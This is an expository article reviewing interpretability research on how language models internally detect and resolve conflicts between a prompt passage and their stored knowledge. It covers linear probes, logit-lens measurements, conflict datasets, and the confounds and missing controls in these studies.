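# How language models internally register conflicts between a passage and their stored knowledge

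## What a context-memory conflict is and how a hidden state is read

A large language model can answer a factual question from its weights, the numerical parameters set during training, or from the text in its prompt, which often includes pages fetched by a search tool. When the two disagree, the model's answer follows one of them or neither, and the user often doesn't learn of the disagreement. Researchers who study these knowledge conflicts want to know which source prevails and why. Some also examine the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, to see whether the disagreement is detectable there even when the answer doesn't show it.

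*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) illustrates a context-memory conflict with the question of whom the US fought in World War I. Suppose a model answers "Germany" when given only the question. The original passage supports this answer: "The United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917". Longpre and colleagues then replace only "Germany" with "Taiwan" in the passage. A model that relied on the passage would now answer "Taiwan", but theirs still answered "Germany", relying on the knowledge stored in its weights.

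Parametric knowledge is what a model can answer from its weights alone. Experimenters measure it by asking the model a question without a passage (a "closed-book" test). It can be false. For example, if a model completes a sentence to say that Paris is the capital of Italy, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, count that as parametric knowledge. Contextual knowledge is what the passage or prompt says. A context-memory conflict occurs when the passage supports a different answer from the one the model gives without it.

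This definition leaves open which source is right, because a model's memory can be wrong too. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) built a benchmark from the Wikidata knowledge graph. On it, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gave a correct closed-book answer 43.4% of the time and a wrong one 44.6% of the time. A passage that contradicts such a model's memory may well be correcting it, so detecting a conflict is a different task from detecting a false passage.

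*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2026) distinguishes context-memory conflict from two related kinds of conflict. In an inter-context conflict, two passages contradict each other, regardless of what the model has stored. In an intra-memory conflict, the inconsistency is in the model's weights. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) traces this inconsistency to training data that contain contradictory versions of a fact. The model can then give different closed-book answers to different wordings of the same question.

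Intra-memory conflict complicates the study of context-memory conflict, because a passage can't clearly contradict a model that has no settled answer. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) screened for it by having each model write out the background to its closed-book answer, giving that text back to the model as evidence, and dropping every item on which the answer changed. On PopQA, a set of questions about Wikidata entities, the answer changed on 2.3% of items for Llama2-70B and 16.6% for Vicuna-33B.

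### The residual stream and the last position

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector. That vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama3-8B. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block copies information in from earlier token positions, and the feed-forward block, or MLP, works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector; each adds its output to it. If we leave aside the normalisation that models such as Llama apply to each block's input, layer l performs the update

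h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is the attention output and m(l) the MLP output. The running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is a hidden state. In Llama3-8B a hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers.

Most of the experiments read the hidden state at the last position of the prompt. A token can draw only on the tokens before it, so this is the only position where the state can reflect both the passage and the complete question. The model also uses this state to produce the first token of its answer. It multiplies the final-layer state by a matrix that gives a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and greedy decoding picks the token with the highest score. In the World War I example, the final-layer state must therefore contain the information that leads the model to favor "Germany" or "Taiwan". Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024),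 in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, chose the position for this reason. A signal found there is present before the model has produced any of its answer.

The simplest way to read a hidden state is to use the model's own scores. The logit margin is the difference between the scores of two candidate answer tokens, here "Germany" and "Taiwan". A technique called the logit lens computes this difference at an earlier layer by decoding that layer's hidden state as though it were the last. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, used it on questions about capital cities and found that the two answers separate decisively only in the second half of the network. But the lens detects only information that already amounts to a preference between words. The hidden state may encode the disagreement between the passage and the weights in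 another form, and detecting it then requires a classifier trained for that purpose.

### Linear probes and how to score them

The usual classifier is a linear probe, which is a logistic regression on the hidden state (or on the output of an attention or MLP block):

P(y = 1 | x) = sigmoid(xW)

Here x is the activation, W is a column of learned weights with one entry per coordinate of x, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The language model's weights stay fixed. A larger classifier might compute the label itself, but a weighted sum can only detect information that already lies along a single direction in activation space.

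What the probe learns depends on the labels. For a conflict probe, Zhao and colleagues collect activations from questions with a passage that supports the model's closed-book answer and from questions with a passage that contradicts it, then train the probe to tell the two groups apart. For a source probe, they use only the contradicting passages and label the activations by whether the model then gave the passage's answer or its own. They exclude answers that match neither.

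Training adjusts W to minimise −log P(y = yᵢ) + λ‖W‖₁, where yᵢ is the true label. The second term, with λ set to 0.0003, penalises large weights and pushes many of them to zero. Zhao and colleagues repeat each training run with 20 random seeds and test the probe on questions that were not used in training.

Tighidet and colleagues make the test harder for their source probes by holding out a whole group of relations, such as official religions, and training on the remaining groups. They also keep similar subjects and objects from appearing in both the training and test sets, so a probe gains little by memorising topics. As a control, they probe the first token of the prompt. The contradiction has not yet appeared at that point, so a probe that beats chance there must be using something about the subject.

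Accuracy is the share of test items that the probe labels correctly, usually with a cut-off of 0.5. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. If a model follows the passage on 95 items out of 100, a source probe that always outputs "passage" scores 95% without having learned anything, which is why Tighidet and colleagues balance their data. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. It is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so a perfect probe gets 1.0, while a probe that guesses or always outputs "passage" gets 0.5. Neither number measures whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

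### Four sources of test conflicts

NQSwap applies the Germany-to-Taiwan procedure to Natural Questions, a dataset of questions people asked a search engine. Software finds answers that are named entities and replaces every mention in the passage with another entity of the same type, drawn from the other answers in the dataset. Human graders for Longpre and colleagues judged 84% of these substitutions fluent, compared with 98% of the original passages. A conflict probe trained on swapped and unswapped passages could therefore get part of its score by detecting clumsy text.

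In *Why So Gullible?*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) built the Macnoise dataset by having GPT-4 write contradicting documents, because documents made by the swap looked unrealistic. They intended it for studying conflicts between retrieved documents, but later probing work reuses it for conflicts between a document and the model's memory.

Zhao and colleagues call the data of Xie and colleagues ConflictQA. To build it, Xie and colleagues start from the model's own closed-book answer, change it to another entity of the same type (or flip it, for true-or-false questions), and have ChatGPT write a passage supporting the new answer. A second model then checks that the passage supports it.

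*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel as a test of consistency, with 328 fill-in-the-blank paraphrases for 38 relations, such as a company and its headquarters. Tighidet and colleagues turn ParaRel's facts into one-sentence conflicts. They replace the object the model supplies with one of the objects to which it assigns the lowest probability for that relation ("Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan"), then ask the model for the fact. These conflicts are stark, and a probe that detects them well might do worse on a believable error.

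### Which source the answer follows

In early experiments, models often answered from memory even when the passage contradicted it. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models, which are small by present standards, and tested them on questions they had answered correctly, after replacing the answer in the passage with a different one. The model trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the new answer on more than half the items, and it gave the original answer on up to 20%. A model trained on news questions gave the original answer on up to 75%. Two years later, Xie and colleagues reported nearly the opposite. They gave models two fluent passages that contradicted the remembered answer and none that supported it. In the PopQA cases where the model chose either the remembered answer or the passages' answer, ChatGPT kept to its memory 3.7% of the time and GPT-4 8.9%.

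Xie and colleagues tested the same models on both kinds of passage. With swapped passages, the models, especially the closed commercial ones, stuck to their stored answers. With passages written from scratch, they gave the passage's answer instead. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to coherence, because a swapped passage keeps details that don't fit the new answer. For example, when London replaces Washington, D.C. as the American capital, the next clause still mentions the Washington Monument. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024) reports figures consistent with this explanation. Llama3-8B gave the passage's answer on 43% of NQSwap items and its stored answer on 27%. On Macnoise, the figures were 69% and 19%.

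The best recent evidence for coherence comes from Fouilhé and colleagues, who tested 31 models. In every model, replacing a one-sentence false claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens raised the probability of the passage's answer, by a median of 0.19. Length may explain some of this rise. When they put a paragraph about plant cells between the false claim and the question, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model followed the claim 93% of the time, up from 29%. But the added paragraph often made models from other families follow the claim less, so length alone cannot explain a rise in all 31 models.

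In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tries to reconcile the whole literature by proposing that earlier studies mixed up three situations. In the first, the model sees a document by itself, and the document's coherence matters most. In the second, the model sees the document after giving its own answer, and its familiarity with the fact matters most. In the third, an instruction names the source to use. The claim about coherence rests on the older papers, but the study tests the other two situations on recent models with one-sentence false documents. The table gives the percentage of items on which each model adopted the document's answer.

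| Model | Document alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

Instructing the models to use only the document brought all five to essentially 100%. For the middle column, the prompt also included a statement that a new source disagreed, which may have contributed to the drop along with the model's earlier answer.

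The results in the middle column vary with how well known the fact is. Llama 4 Maverick switched to the document on 84.6% of obscure facts and 53.8% of well-known ones. The other models also switched more often on obscure facts, though the difference was slight for Gemini. Fouilhé and colleagues found that how often a country's name occurs in text had a clear effect in 17 of their 31 models and none in Qwen3-32B. They also point out that some apparent deference to the passage occurs because the model doesn't have the fact stored. The smaller Pythia models never chose a remembered author over a false one, but they could not name the authors without a passage either. How often a fact changes may matter too. Surprisingly, in work that Augenstein summarises, passages more easily overrode facts that never change than facts that change regularly.

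Sun and colleagues agree with Jeripity Venkata that the effect of conflict depends on the task, but their results are less reassuring about instructions. Conflict hardly affected tasks that only required copying from the passage. On tasks that called for the model's own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with it, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. GPT-5.5 did well in the table, but its prompt warned that the document might contain errors, and the contradiction was a single bare sentence. Wording can matter as much as substance. In tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, starting the question with "Of course" instead of using a question-and-answer format shifted Qwen3-14B's reliance on memory by 95 percentage points.

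A model can also abstain by declining to answer, or disclose the conflict by telling the user that the passage disagrees with its stored knowledge. Scores that count only two possible answers miss both behaviors. Pham Van and Tran gave Llama-3.1-8B false knowledge-graph facts on questions it could answer correctly without them. The model was right 12% of the time, was wrong 20% of the time, and abstained on the remaining two thirds or so.

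All these rates come from conflicts that experimenters constructed. Augenstein reports that when her group collected real retrieved evidence for fact-checking, it rarely contradicted the models' memory outright, and the models rejected it less often than synthetic tests had suggested.

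## Probing experiments that detect whether a passage contradicts stored knowledge

### The original experiment and its replications

The claim that language models register contradictions internally goes back to the conflict probes Zhao and colleagues published in October 2024. In the World War I example, such a probe must determine from Llama3-8B's activations whether the passage named Germany or Taiwan.

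Zhao and colleagues included the same three worked examples in every prompt to keep the answers in the same format. At each of the 32 layers, they trained separate probes on the hidden state, the attention output and the MLP output, for a total of 96 probing tasks.

On NQSwap, probe accuracy was at chance in the early layers, began to rise at around layer 8, and peaked at about 90% at layers 13 and 14. It then declined slightly up to the last layer. After layer 14, probes on the attention and MLP outputs did much worse than probes on the hidden state. The hidden state is a running sum, so it can carry information forward that no later block adds again, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that this happens here. Their source probes peaked slightly later, at around layer 16.

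The layer where the signal begins is less certain than the layer where it peaks. AUROC rises from the first layer onward, while accuracy is still at chance. This can happen when a probe scores the conflicting prompts higher than the others but puts both groups on the same side of the 0.5 cut-off. The penalty on large weights may also hide an early signal, because hidden states tend to be smaller in early layers, so a probe needs larger weights to separate them.

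The same profile appeared in Llama2-7B on NQSwap, Macnoise and ConflictQA, again peaking around layers 13 and 14. Zhao and colleagues also tested Gemma2-9B on NQSwap in their companion paper on steering with sparse features. AUROC again rose up to the middle layers and then fell, especially for the attention and MLP outputs. So the result doesn't depend on one model or one way of making conflicts, although all three models are small and none is recent.

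Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio (2026) also independently repeated the Llama3-8B experiment in *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*. They reached about 80% accuracy at layer 13, which agrees with the original on the layer but is ten points less accurate.

### What else the probes might detect

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models have "internal mechanisms for identifying conflicts". But the two groups of prompts differ in their text as well as in whether they contradict the model's memory, so a probe that separates them might instead be detecting an altered passage or an unlikely answer.

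The design rules out some shortcuts. The probe can't rely on the topic, because both versions of a passage go with the same question. The name alone also reveals little, since "Taiwan" can be an original answer elsewhere in the dataset. That leaves how well the name fits the surrounding text. It may fit poorly because the passage is no longer coherent, because the answer is implausible on general grounds, or because the model has stored a different answer, and only the last of these is a context-memory conflict.

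Obvious clumsiness in the swapped passages can't explain scores of 80% or 90%. Graders for Longpre and colleagues found 16% of the swapped passages clumsy, compared with 2% of the originals. A detector that flagged only those passages would be 57% accurate on a balanced set.

Subtler incoherence is harder to dismiss, because the unchanged parts of a passage can conflict with the swapped answer. For example, a passage edited to make London the American capital might still mention the Washington Monument. A model could register this mismatch without consulting any stored fact about the question. *ContraTales*, a dataset from *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), isolates this kind of contradiction. Each story opens with a fact such as "Jack had been bald for 10 years", continues with several neutral sentences, and ends with a sentence that is either consistent with the opening or contradicts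 it. Jack is invented, so the model has nothing stored about him. A probe that separates the two endings would be detecting a contradiction within the text, and a probe trained on NQSwap could be doing the same.

A probe might also be detecting general implausibility. Suppose a question asks who directed an obscure Japanese film of the 1950s, and the altered passage names an American senator. A model that never learned who directed the film could still treat the senator as an unlikely answer. Its hidden state would then differ between the original and altered prompts, even though the passage contradicts no answer the model would have given.

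Chance accuracy in the early layers is a weak safeguard against all this. Before the first layer, the vector at the last position is the embedding of the prompt's final token, which is the same in both groups. Until attention copies something in from the passage, a probe at that position can't detect anything about the passage, including whether it contains the word "Taiwan". The rise from layer 8 therefore shows when some information about the passage arrives, but not what that information is. A more demanding check would train the same classifier on activations from a much smaller model that hasn't stored the facts. If that probe did as well, stored knowledge wouldn't be needed to explain the result.

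A language model wrote the contradicting passages in Macnoise and ConflictQA, which avoids the mechanical swap but introduces another difference between supporting and contradicting passages. In ConflictQA, the two come from different models, so a probe could partly separate them by prose style. The similar layer profiles don't rule this out, because almost any property of the passage has to reach the last position before a probe can find it there.

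The labels in the replication by Laraspata and colleagues raise a more specific doubt. They used all 4,746 pairs of passages in NQSwap and labelled each prompt by whether it contained the original or the swapped passage. If Llama3-8B has no stored answer to a question, neither passage contradicts its memory, but the swapped one still counts as a conflict. We can work out how well a perfect detector of context-memory conflict would score on such labels. Let k be the share of questions for which the model stores the original passage's answer. The detector gets both prompts right for these. For almost all other questions, either both passages contradict the model's memory or neither does, so the detector gives both the same label and gets one of them right. Its accuracy is then

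k + (1 − k)/2 = (1 + k)/2

To reach 80%, k has to be 60%, which is high for an 8-billion-parameter model. Even the larger and newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B fell well short of 60% on Pham Van and Tran's Wikidata questions, though Natural Questions may be easier. The probe may well be responding to swaps on questions where the model has no stored answer to contradict. However, a model can weakly favor the right answer without producing it, and a swap would still conflict with that preference. Zhao and colleagues define their groups by the model's closed-book answer, which might account for some of their higher score.

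### How well the probes transfer to other data

A probe that relies on quirks of one dataset should fail on others. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) tests this with probes that form part of a system for making models follow retrieved text. The system splits a document into single statements, passes each one through the model, and applies a probe to the resulting hidden state. The training data come from MQuAKE, a dataset for editing the facts stored in a model, which pairs each original fact with an altered version. The table gives the probes' accuracy, in per cent, on held-out MQuAKE items and on three question-answering datasets not used in training.

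| Model | MQuAKE | FaithEval | ConFiQA | SQuAD with conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 97.3 | 86.7 | 87.5 | 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 96.5 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 79.6 |
| Mistral 0.3 | 98.4 | 87.4 | 88.8 | 82.6 |

Accuracy drops by roughly 10 to 17 points, which suggests that part of the MQuAKE score comes from cues specific to MQuAKE. But most of the ability carries over, so the probes have learned more than just the style of that dataset. They could still have learned to spot implausible statements in general, because the test doesn't include statements about facts the model has never learned.

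The paper also provides limited evidence about linear probes. It infers that the two kinds of statement are linearly separable from t-SNE plots, which reduce hidden states to two dimensions and can exaggerate the gap between clusters. The probes in the table are small three-layer neural networks. In one comparison, a two-layer version trained on 200 examples scored 56.4%, while the standard version, trained on 1,000, scored 86.7%. The clusters became less distinct when the experimenters mixed in passages that were related to the question but irrelevant to the answer. Retrieved text often contains such material.

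Laraspata and colleagues trained conflict probes on NQSwap and applied them to Llama3-8B as it processed questions paired with hallucinations, or false answers, written by other models. The datasets included HaluBench, with 14,900 items from fields such as finance and medicine, and Mu-SHROOM, with 2,401 items in 14 languages. They hypothesised that a false answer in the prompt would conflict with the model's stored knowledge and activate the probe. They concluded that the activation patterns of hallucinations can't be fully explained by those of knowledge conflicts. The probes may have learned to detect swapped passages instead of conflicts. However, the result fits equally well with a genuine conflict probe, because Llama3-8B may not have known the right answers, leaving no conflict to detect.

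### The control that would decide it

A test is still missing that makes the same swaps on facts the model does not know. A probe that detects context-memory conflict should not flag those passages, while one that detects altered text or implausible answers should score them about the same as passages about facts the model knows. The table below lists other cases where these explanations predict different results.

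| Prompt | Score if the probe detects context-memory conflict | Score if it detects altered text | Score if it detects implausible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passage; model stores the same answer | Low | Low | Low |
| Swapped passage; model stores the original answer | High | High | High |
| Swapped passage; model stores no answer | Low | High | High |
| Original passage; model stores a different, wrong answer | High | Low | Low |
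| Passage with an alias for the answer; model stores the answer | Low | High | Low |

The usual training data contrast the top two rows, where all three explanations agree. The alias row would be easy to add, because replacing an answer with another name for the same thing is already one of the standard kinds of substitution, according to *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024). Passages that correct a model's wrong answer would also be useful, because they create a conflict without any editing.

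A wrong closed-book answer isn't enough to show that a model has no stored answer. The wrong answer may itself be firmly stored, in which case even the original passage contradicts the model's stored knowledge. Inconsistent answers across rewordings of the question would be better evidence that nothing is stored. *Desiderata* points out that when a model fails to give the original answer, the replacement may happen to match what the model has stored. Experimenters would need to compare the model's answer with both versions of the passage.

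No published study appears to have run this control on a probe trained with swapped passages. *Desiderata* separates known from unknown facts, but it examines models' answers, not their activations. The closest attempt on activations is *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025), which is about updating a model's knowledge through further training. It trains classifiers to sort incoming facts into familiar, novel and "dissonant" ones, which contradict something the model already stores. The passage experiments lack the novel category, facts that are new to the model but contradict nothing it stores.

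The classifiers could separate the three groups in GPT-2, which makes it more plausible that models treat contradiction differently from novelty. This doesn't show that conflict probes can make the same distinction, because the items are single facts without a surrounding passage, and the classifiers use gradients, which measure how the weights would have to change to fit the fact, as well as activations. The novel facts are also fictitious, so a classifier might recognise them by their unfamiliar names.

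A stricter design would keep the text fixed and vary what the model has learned. Experimenters could train one copy of a model on facts about invented people, leave those facts out of another copy's training, and then give both copies the same passage contradicting them. Any clumsy wording or implausible answers would be the same for both copies, so they could not explain a difference in the probe's output. If the probe responded only in the copy that had learned the facts, that would be strong evidence that models register the conflict between context and memory itself.

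### Probing every token of a long chain of reasoning

Zhao and colleagues measure before the answer begins. Reasoning models write hundreds of words before their final answer, and a contradiction could matter at any point in them. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore probed each token as it appeared, using three models that accept both images and text: R1-Onevision-7B, Ocean-R1-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2V-11B-cot.

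Each prompt contained one of three types of conflict. In a vision-text conflict, a misleading description accompanies a photograph. In a vision-prior conflict, an AI-generated image defies common sense, such as a boat sailing on desert sand. The prior-text conflicts are the closest to context-memory conflict. They are based on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions. The model receives a list of wrong answers, a question about whether they are the reason, and an instruction to use its own knowledge if they aren't.

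Tang and colleagues collected 7,522 chains of reasoning. GPT-5 split each chain into short factual claims and labelled every claim as supported or as one of the three types of conflict. Human annotators checked a tenth of the roughly 155,000 claims, with high agreement on the labels (a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Depending on the model, between 78% and 90% of the chains contained at least one conflict claim, but only about 4% to 7% of the tokens belonged to one. The linear probe classifies each token as no conflict or one of the three types, and its training gives extra weight to the rare conflict tokens.

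For prior-text conflicts, the linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97 on individual tokens. Taking the highest token score within each labelled claim raised this to between 0.98 and 0.99. Across all classes, the claim-level AUROC was 0.93 to 0.99. Larger, non-linear probes did slightly worse on prior-text conflicts, so a linear boundary seems to be enough.

However, the per-claim figures overstate how well the probe would detect conflicts while the model is writing. They depend on knowing where each claim starts and ends, and they use the probe's score for the class that GPT-5 had assigned. Neither would be available during generation. Scored token by token, the probe correctly left 88.7% of tokens without a conflict unflagged, but it missed 46.6% of those with one. For vision-prior conflicts, it missed 67.1%. If 5% of tokens belong to conflict claims, the overall error rates imply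 that only about one in five flagged tokens belongs to such a claim.

The definition of the labels is also a problem. GPT-5 was instructed to label a claim a prior-text conflict if the claim accepts a false assumption in the prompt, so a model that notices the assumption and argues against it produces claims labeled "supported". The probe therefore learns to detect where a model repeats a falsehood, which is different from detecting that two sources disagree. Tang and colleagues also use TruthfulQA's reference answers as the standard instead of measuring each model's stored answer. When a question invites a misconception, the model may share it, and then the false suggestion agrees with its memory.

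Prompt format is also a confound, because each type of conflict comes from its own dataset and has its own format. When the probes' token labels are used to identify the type of conflict in a whole chain, they get 100% of the prior-text cases right in two of the models, but recognising the format would produce the same result. The AUROC for prior-text conflicts has the same weakness, because many of the negative tokens come from image prompts. Detecting whether there is a conflict of any type is less exposed to this confound, and the probe missed almost half of the conflicts on that task.

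Tang and colleagues respond to the concern that their results are artefacts by pointing to the agreement among their three models. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because all three received the same kinds of prompt and the same annotation, and two derive from the same base model, Qwen2.5-VL.

### Conflicts within memory appear in the final layers

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, deliberately created intra-memory conflicts. They generated biographies of invented people, 1,000 of whom had two versions that disagreed about a university or an employer. They continued training one copy of GPT2-XL on all the biographies and another on the same set without the second versions. Both copies then completed the same sentences, such as one stating where a certain person studies. Only the models' memory differed, not the text they were given, a control that the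 context-memory probes lack.

Pham and colleagues used the logit lens, rather than a trained probe, to decode a next-token prediction at each layer. They then computed the prediction's entropy, which is low when one token has most of the probability and higher when several compete. Entropy fell similarly for the consistent and conflicted copies through the middle layers, and diverged only at layer 40 of 48. From that layer on, it kept falling towards zero for the consistent copy but rose for the conflicted copy as probability moved to the competing answers. Qwen3-4B, OPT-2.7B and Llama-3.2-1B showed the same pattern.

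Pham and colleagues also found the same region by intervention. They copied the output of a single attention layer from the consistent model into the conflicted one, and the answer changed most often when the layer was near the end. In Llama-3.2-1B, the best layer was the same for invented people and real-world facts, but the success rate was 61.9% for invented people and 42.5% for real-world facts. In GPT2-XL, the rates were 21.4% and 14.1%.

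The studies put the signal at quite different depths.

| Study | Model | Measurement | Where the signal is strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama3-8B | Linear probe at the end of the prompt | Layers 13–14 of 32 |
| *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* | Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Divergence between hidden states for aligned and conflicting statements | Layer 64 of 64 |
| Tang and colleagues | R1-Onevision and Ocean-R1 | Probe on tokens of the reasoning | Layers 15–22 of 28 |
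| Tang and colleagues | Llama-3.2V | Probe on tokens of the reasoning | Layer 39 of 40 |
| Pham and colleagues | GPT2-XL | Entropy under the logit lens | Layers 40–47 of 48 |

The measurements differ too much to show that models register a contradicting passage in their middle layers and their own inconsistency only in their last ones. The logit lens tends to detect a conflict late, as it did for Fouilhé and colleagues even when the contradiction came from the prompt. A trained probe might find an earlier trace in Pham and colleagues' models. Trained probes do not all agree on the middle layers either, as Llama-3.2V shows. In the Qwen model, the divergence was 0.663 at layer 16, fell to 0.480 at layer 32 and reached 0.698 at layer 64, so the rise with depth is uneven.

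Pham and colleagues also looked for attention heads (the parallel units within an attention block) that might handle conflicts in general. They selected heads that contributed strongly in at least half of the conflicts and replaced their outputs with those from the consistent model. On real-world facts, this changed between 2.8% and 29.3% of answers, depending on the model. Pham and colleagues think it more likely that separate circuits retrieve the competing facts and that the stronger signal determines the answer. If so, no component has to represent that there is a conflict, and the uncertainty in the last layers reflects two answers of similar strength. Similarly, the hidden state that Zhao and colleagues probed at layer 14 might contain traces of both "Germany" and "Taiwan", and a classifier could learn to recognise that mixture even if the model never compares the two.

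## Probing experiments that predict which source the answer will follow

Llama3-8B's middle layers may hold traces of both "Germany" and "Taiwan", but the model has to answer with one of them or with a third word. A source probe tries to predict which source the answer will follow. Timing matters more for this probe than for a conflict probe, because the answer reveals its source. Once the model has written "Taiwan", anyone can find the word in the passage and conclude that the answer came from there. A probe that uses the hidden state at that point is classifying an existing answer. To predict the source, the probe has to use the hidden state at a prompt token.

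Zhao and colleagues use prompt tokens, as do Tighidet and colleagues. *That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) and *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) use tokens the model has generated.

| Study | Training prompts | Token whose state the probe uses | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Contradicting passages | Last token of the prompt | Before the answer |
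| Tighidet and colleagues | One-sentence contradictions | Planted object; subject and relation in the question | Before the answer |
| Bae and colleagues | Statements about capitals, Olympic winners and Python | First generated token | After the answer begins |
| Brink and colleagues | Passages that leave only one source available | First generated token; last token of the answer's name | After the answer begins |

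### Prediction from the last token of the prompt

The probe of Zhao and colleagues predicts which source the answer will follow about half a forward pass before the model produces the first answer token. The probe is most accurate partway through the network, and the layers above that point finish computing the token in the same pass. This leaves software enough time to alter the activations or stop the output, but the model has already processed the whole passage and question.

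In Llama3-8B on NQSwap, the probe improves gradually from the first layer to layer 16. On Macnoise, and in Llama2-7B, it peaks at around layer 17. The task is easier than forecasting in real use, because Zhao and colleagues drop every item on which the model gives neither the passage's answer nor its stored one. In their companion study on steering, the model gave neither on about 30% of NQSwap items, and someone using the probe wouldn't know in advance which items to drop. At the rates in that study, always guessing "passage" would be right on 61% of the remaining items for NQSwap and 78% for Macnoise, so accuracy on the two datasets isn't comparable unless the classes are balanced first.

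Zhao and colleagues also found a difference that can be measured without training a classifier. When the model goes on to give the passage's answer, a few coordinates of the hidden state hold a larger share of its total magnitude. They call this skewness, but the word usually means asymmetry, which none of their three metrics measures.

- Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the coordinates' distance from their mean, divided by the squared variance. It is high when a few coordinates lie far from the rest.
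- The Hoyer measure is 0 when all coordinates have the same magnitude and 1 when only one of them is non-zero.
- The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, here measures how unequally the magnitude is spread over the coordinates.

For a vector x with d coordinates, the Hoyer measure is

(√d − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√d − 1)

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖x‖₂ is the ordinary length. Neither norm differs significantly between the two groups of prompts. That looks odd, since the measure depends on nothing except their ratio. But both norms can vary a lot from prompt to prompt while the ratio stays almost constant within each group, and then even a small shift in the ratio is visible.

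The difference in skewness appears in layers 20 to 30 of Llama3-8B and from layer 17 in Llama2-7B. It also appears on Macnoise in both models and on ConflictQA in Llama2-7B. Zhao and colleagues found no such pattern in the separate attention and MLP outputs, so it seems to be a property of the running sum.

In Llama3-8B this happens too late to explain a source probe that peaks at layer 16. It falls in the layers where Fouilhé and colleagues could already separate the two candidate answers with the logit lens, so it may be a by-product of selecting a copied word. Zhao and colleagues compare group averages here and don't test how well a cut-off on any of the three measures would sort individual prompts.

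### Prediction for relations the probe has not seen

Tighidet and colleagues gave their probes a harder test, on held-out groups of relations. A typical prompt was "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan. Elvis Presley is a citizen of", which the model completed. They ran Phi-1.5, Pythia-1.4B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B on about 10,000 such prompts. Most completions repeated the object planted in the prompt (here, "Japan"), so balancing them against completions from stored knowledge left only about 2,000 prompts per model. The probes used the attention output, the MLP output and the MLP's inner layer, but not the hidden state.

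Probes worked best at the last token of the relation in the question ("of" in the example), which is also the end of the prompt. A probe there on layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B reached 87%. MLP activations predicted the source better than attention outputs did. Scores varied considerably with the random seed used to select the balanced sample, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points in some cases, but the general pattern held for every seed.

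The average also hides large differences between groups of relations. It weights each group by its size, and the geographic group has 2,815 examples, against 249 for religion and 128 for media. When Brink and colleagues reran this method on Mistral-7B, it scored 0.780 on geographic relations and 0.333 on corporate ones, such as who makes a product. These scores are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and then averages the two results. A probe that gives every item the same label scores exactly 0.333 on a balanced set, so for corporate facts in Mistral-7B the probe had learned nothing that carried over.

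Balanced test sets are necessary for training and scoring, but they differ greatly from the conditions in which a current model works. In the tests by Jeripity Venkata, DeepSeek V3 adopted the answer of a lone false document 96% of the time, so at most 4% of its answers came from memory. If 40 of 1,000 answers came from memory, a source probe with 87% accuracy on both classes would correctly flag about 35 of them as coming from memory and wrongly flag about 125 of the other 960, so only about one flag in five would be right.

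### Familiarity with the fact as a rival explanation

Tighidet and colleagues could already predict the source better than chance at the planted object, "Japan", before the model had processed the question. The prediction may therefore rest on something simpler than a choice between sources, such as how much information the model has stored about Elvis Presley. Their data support this explanation, since subjects for which the models gave their stored answer occur significantly more often in the Pile, a large public training corpus, than subjects for which they repeated the planted one.

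The probes scored about 50% on the first-token control, but this doesn't rule out the possibility that they measure the model's familiarity with the subject. In a transformer, the state at the first token depends on that token alone. For "The Wii U system software", the first token is "The", which carries no information about how well the model knows the product. A better control would be the last token of the subject's first mention ("Presley"), which still precedes the contradiction. If a probe could predict the answer's source from that token, it would be measuring familiarity.

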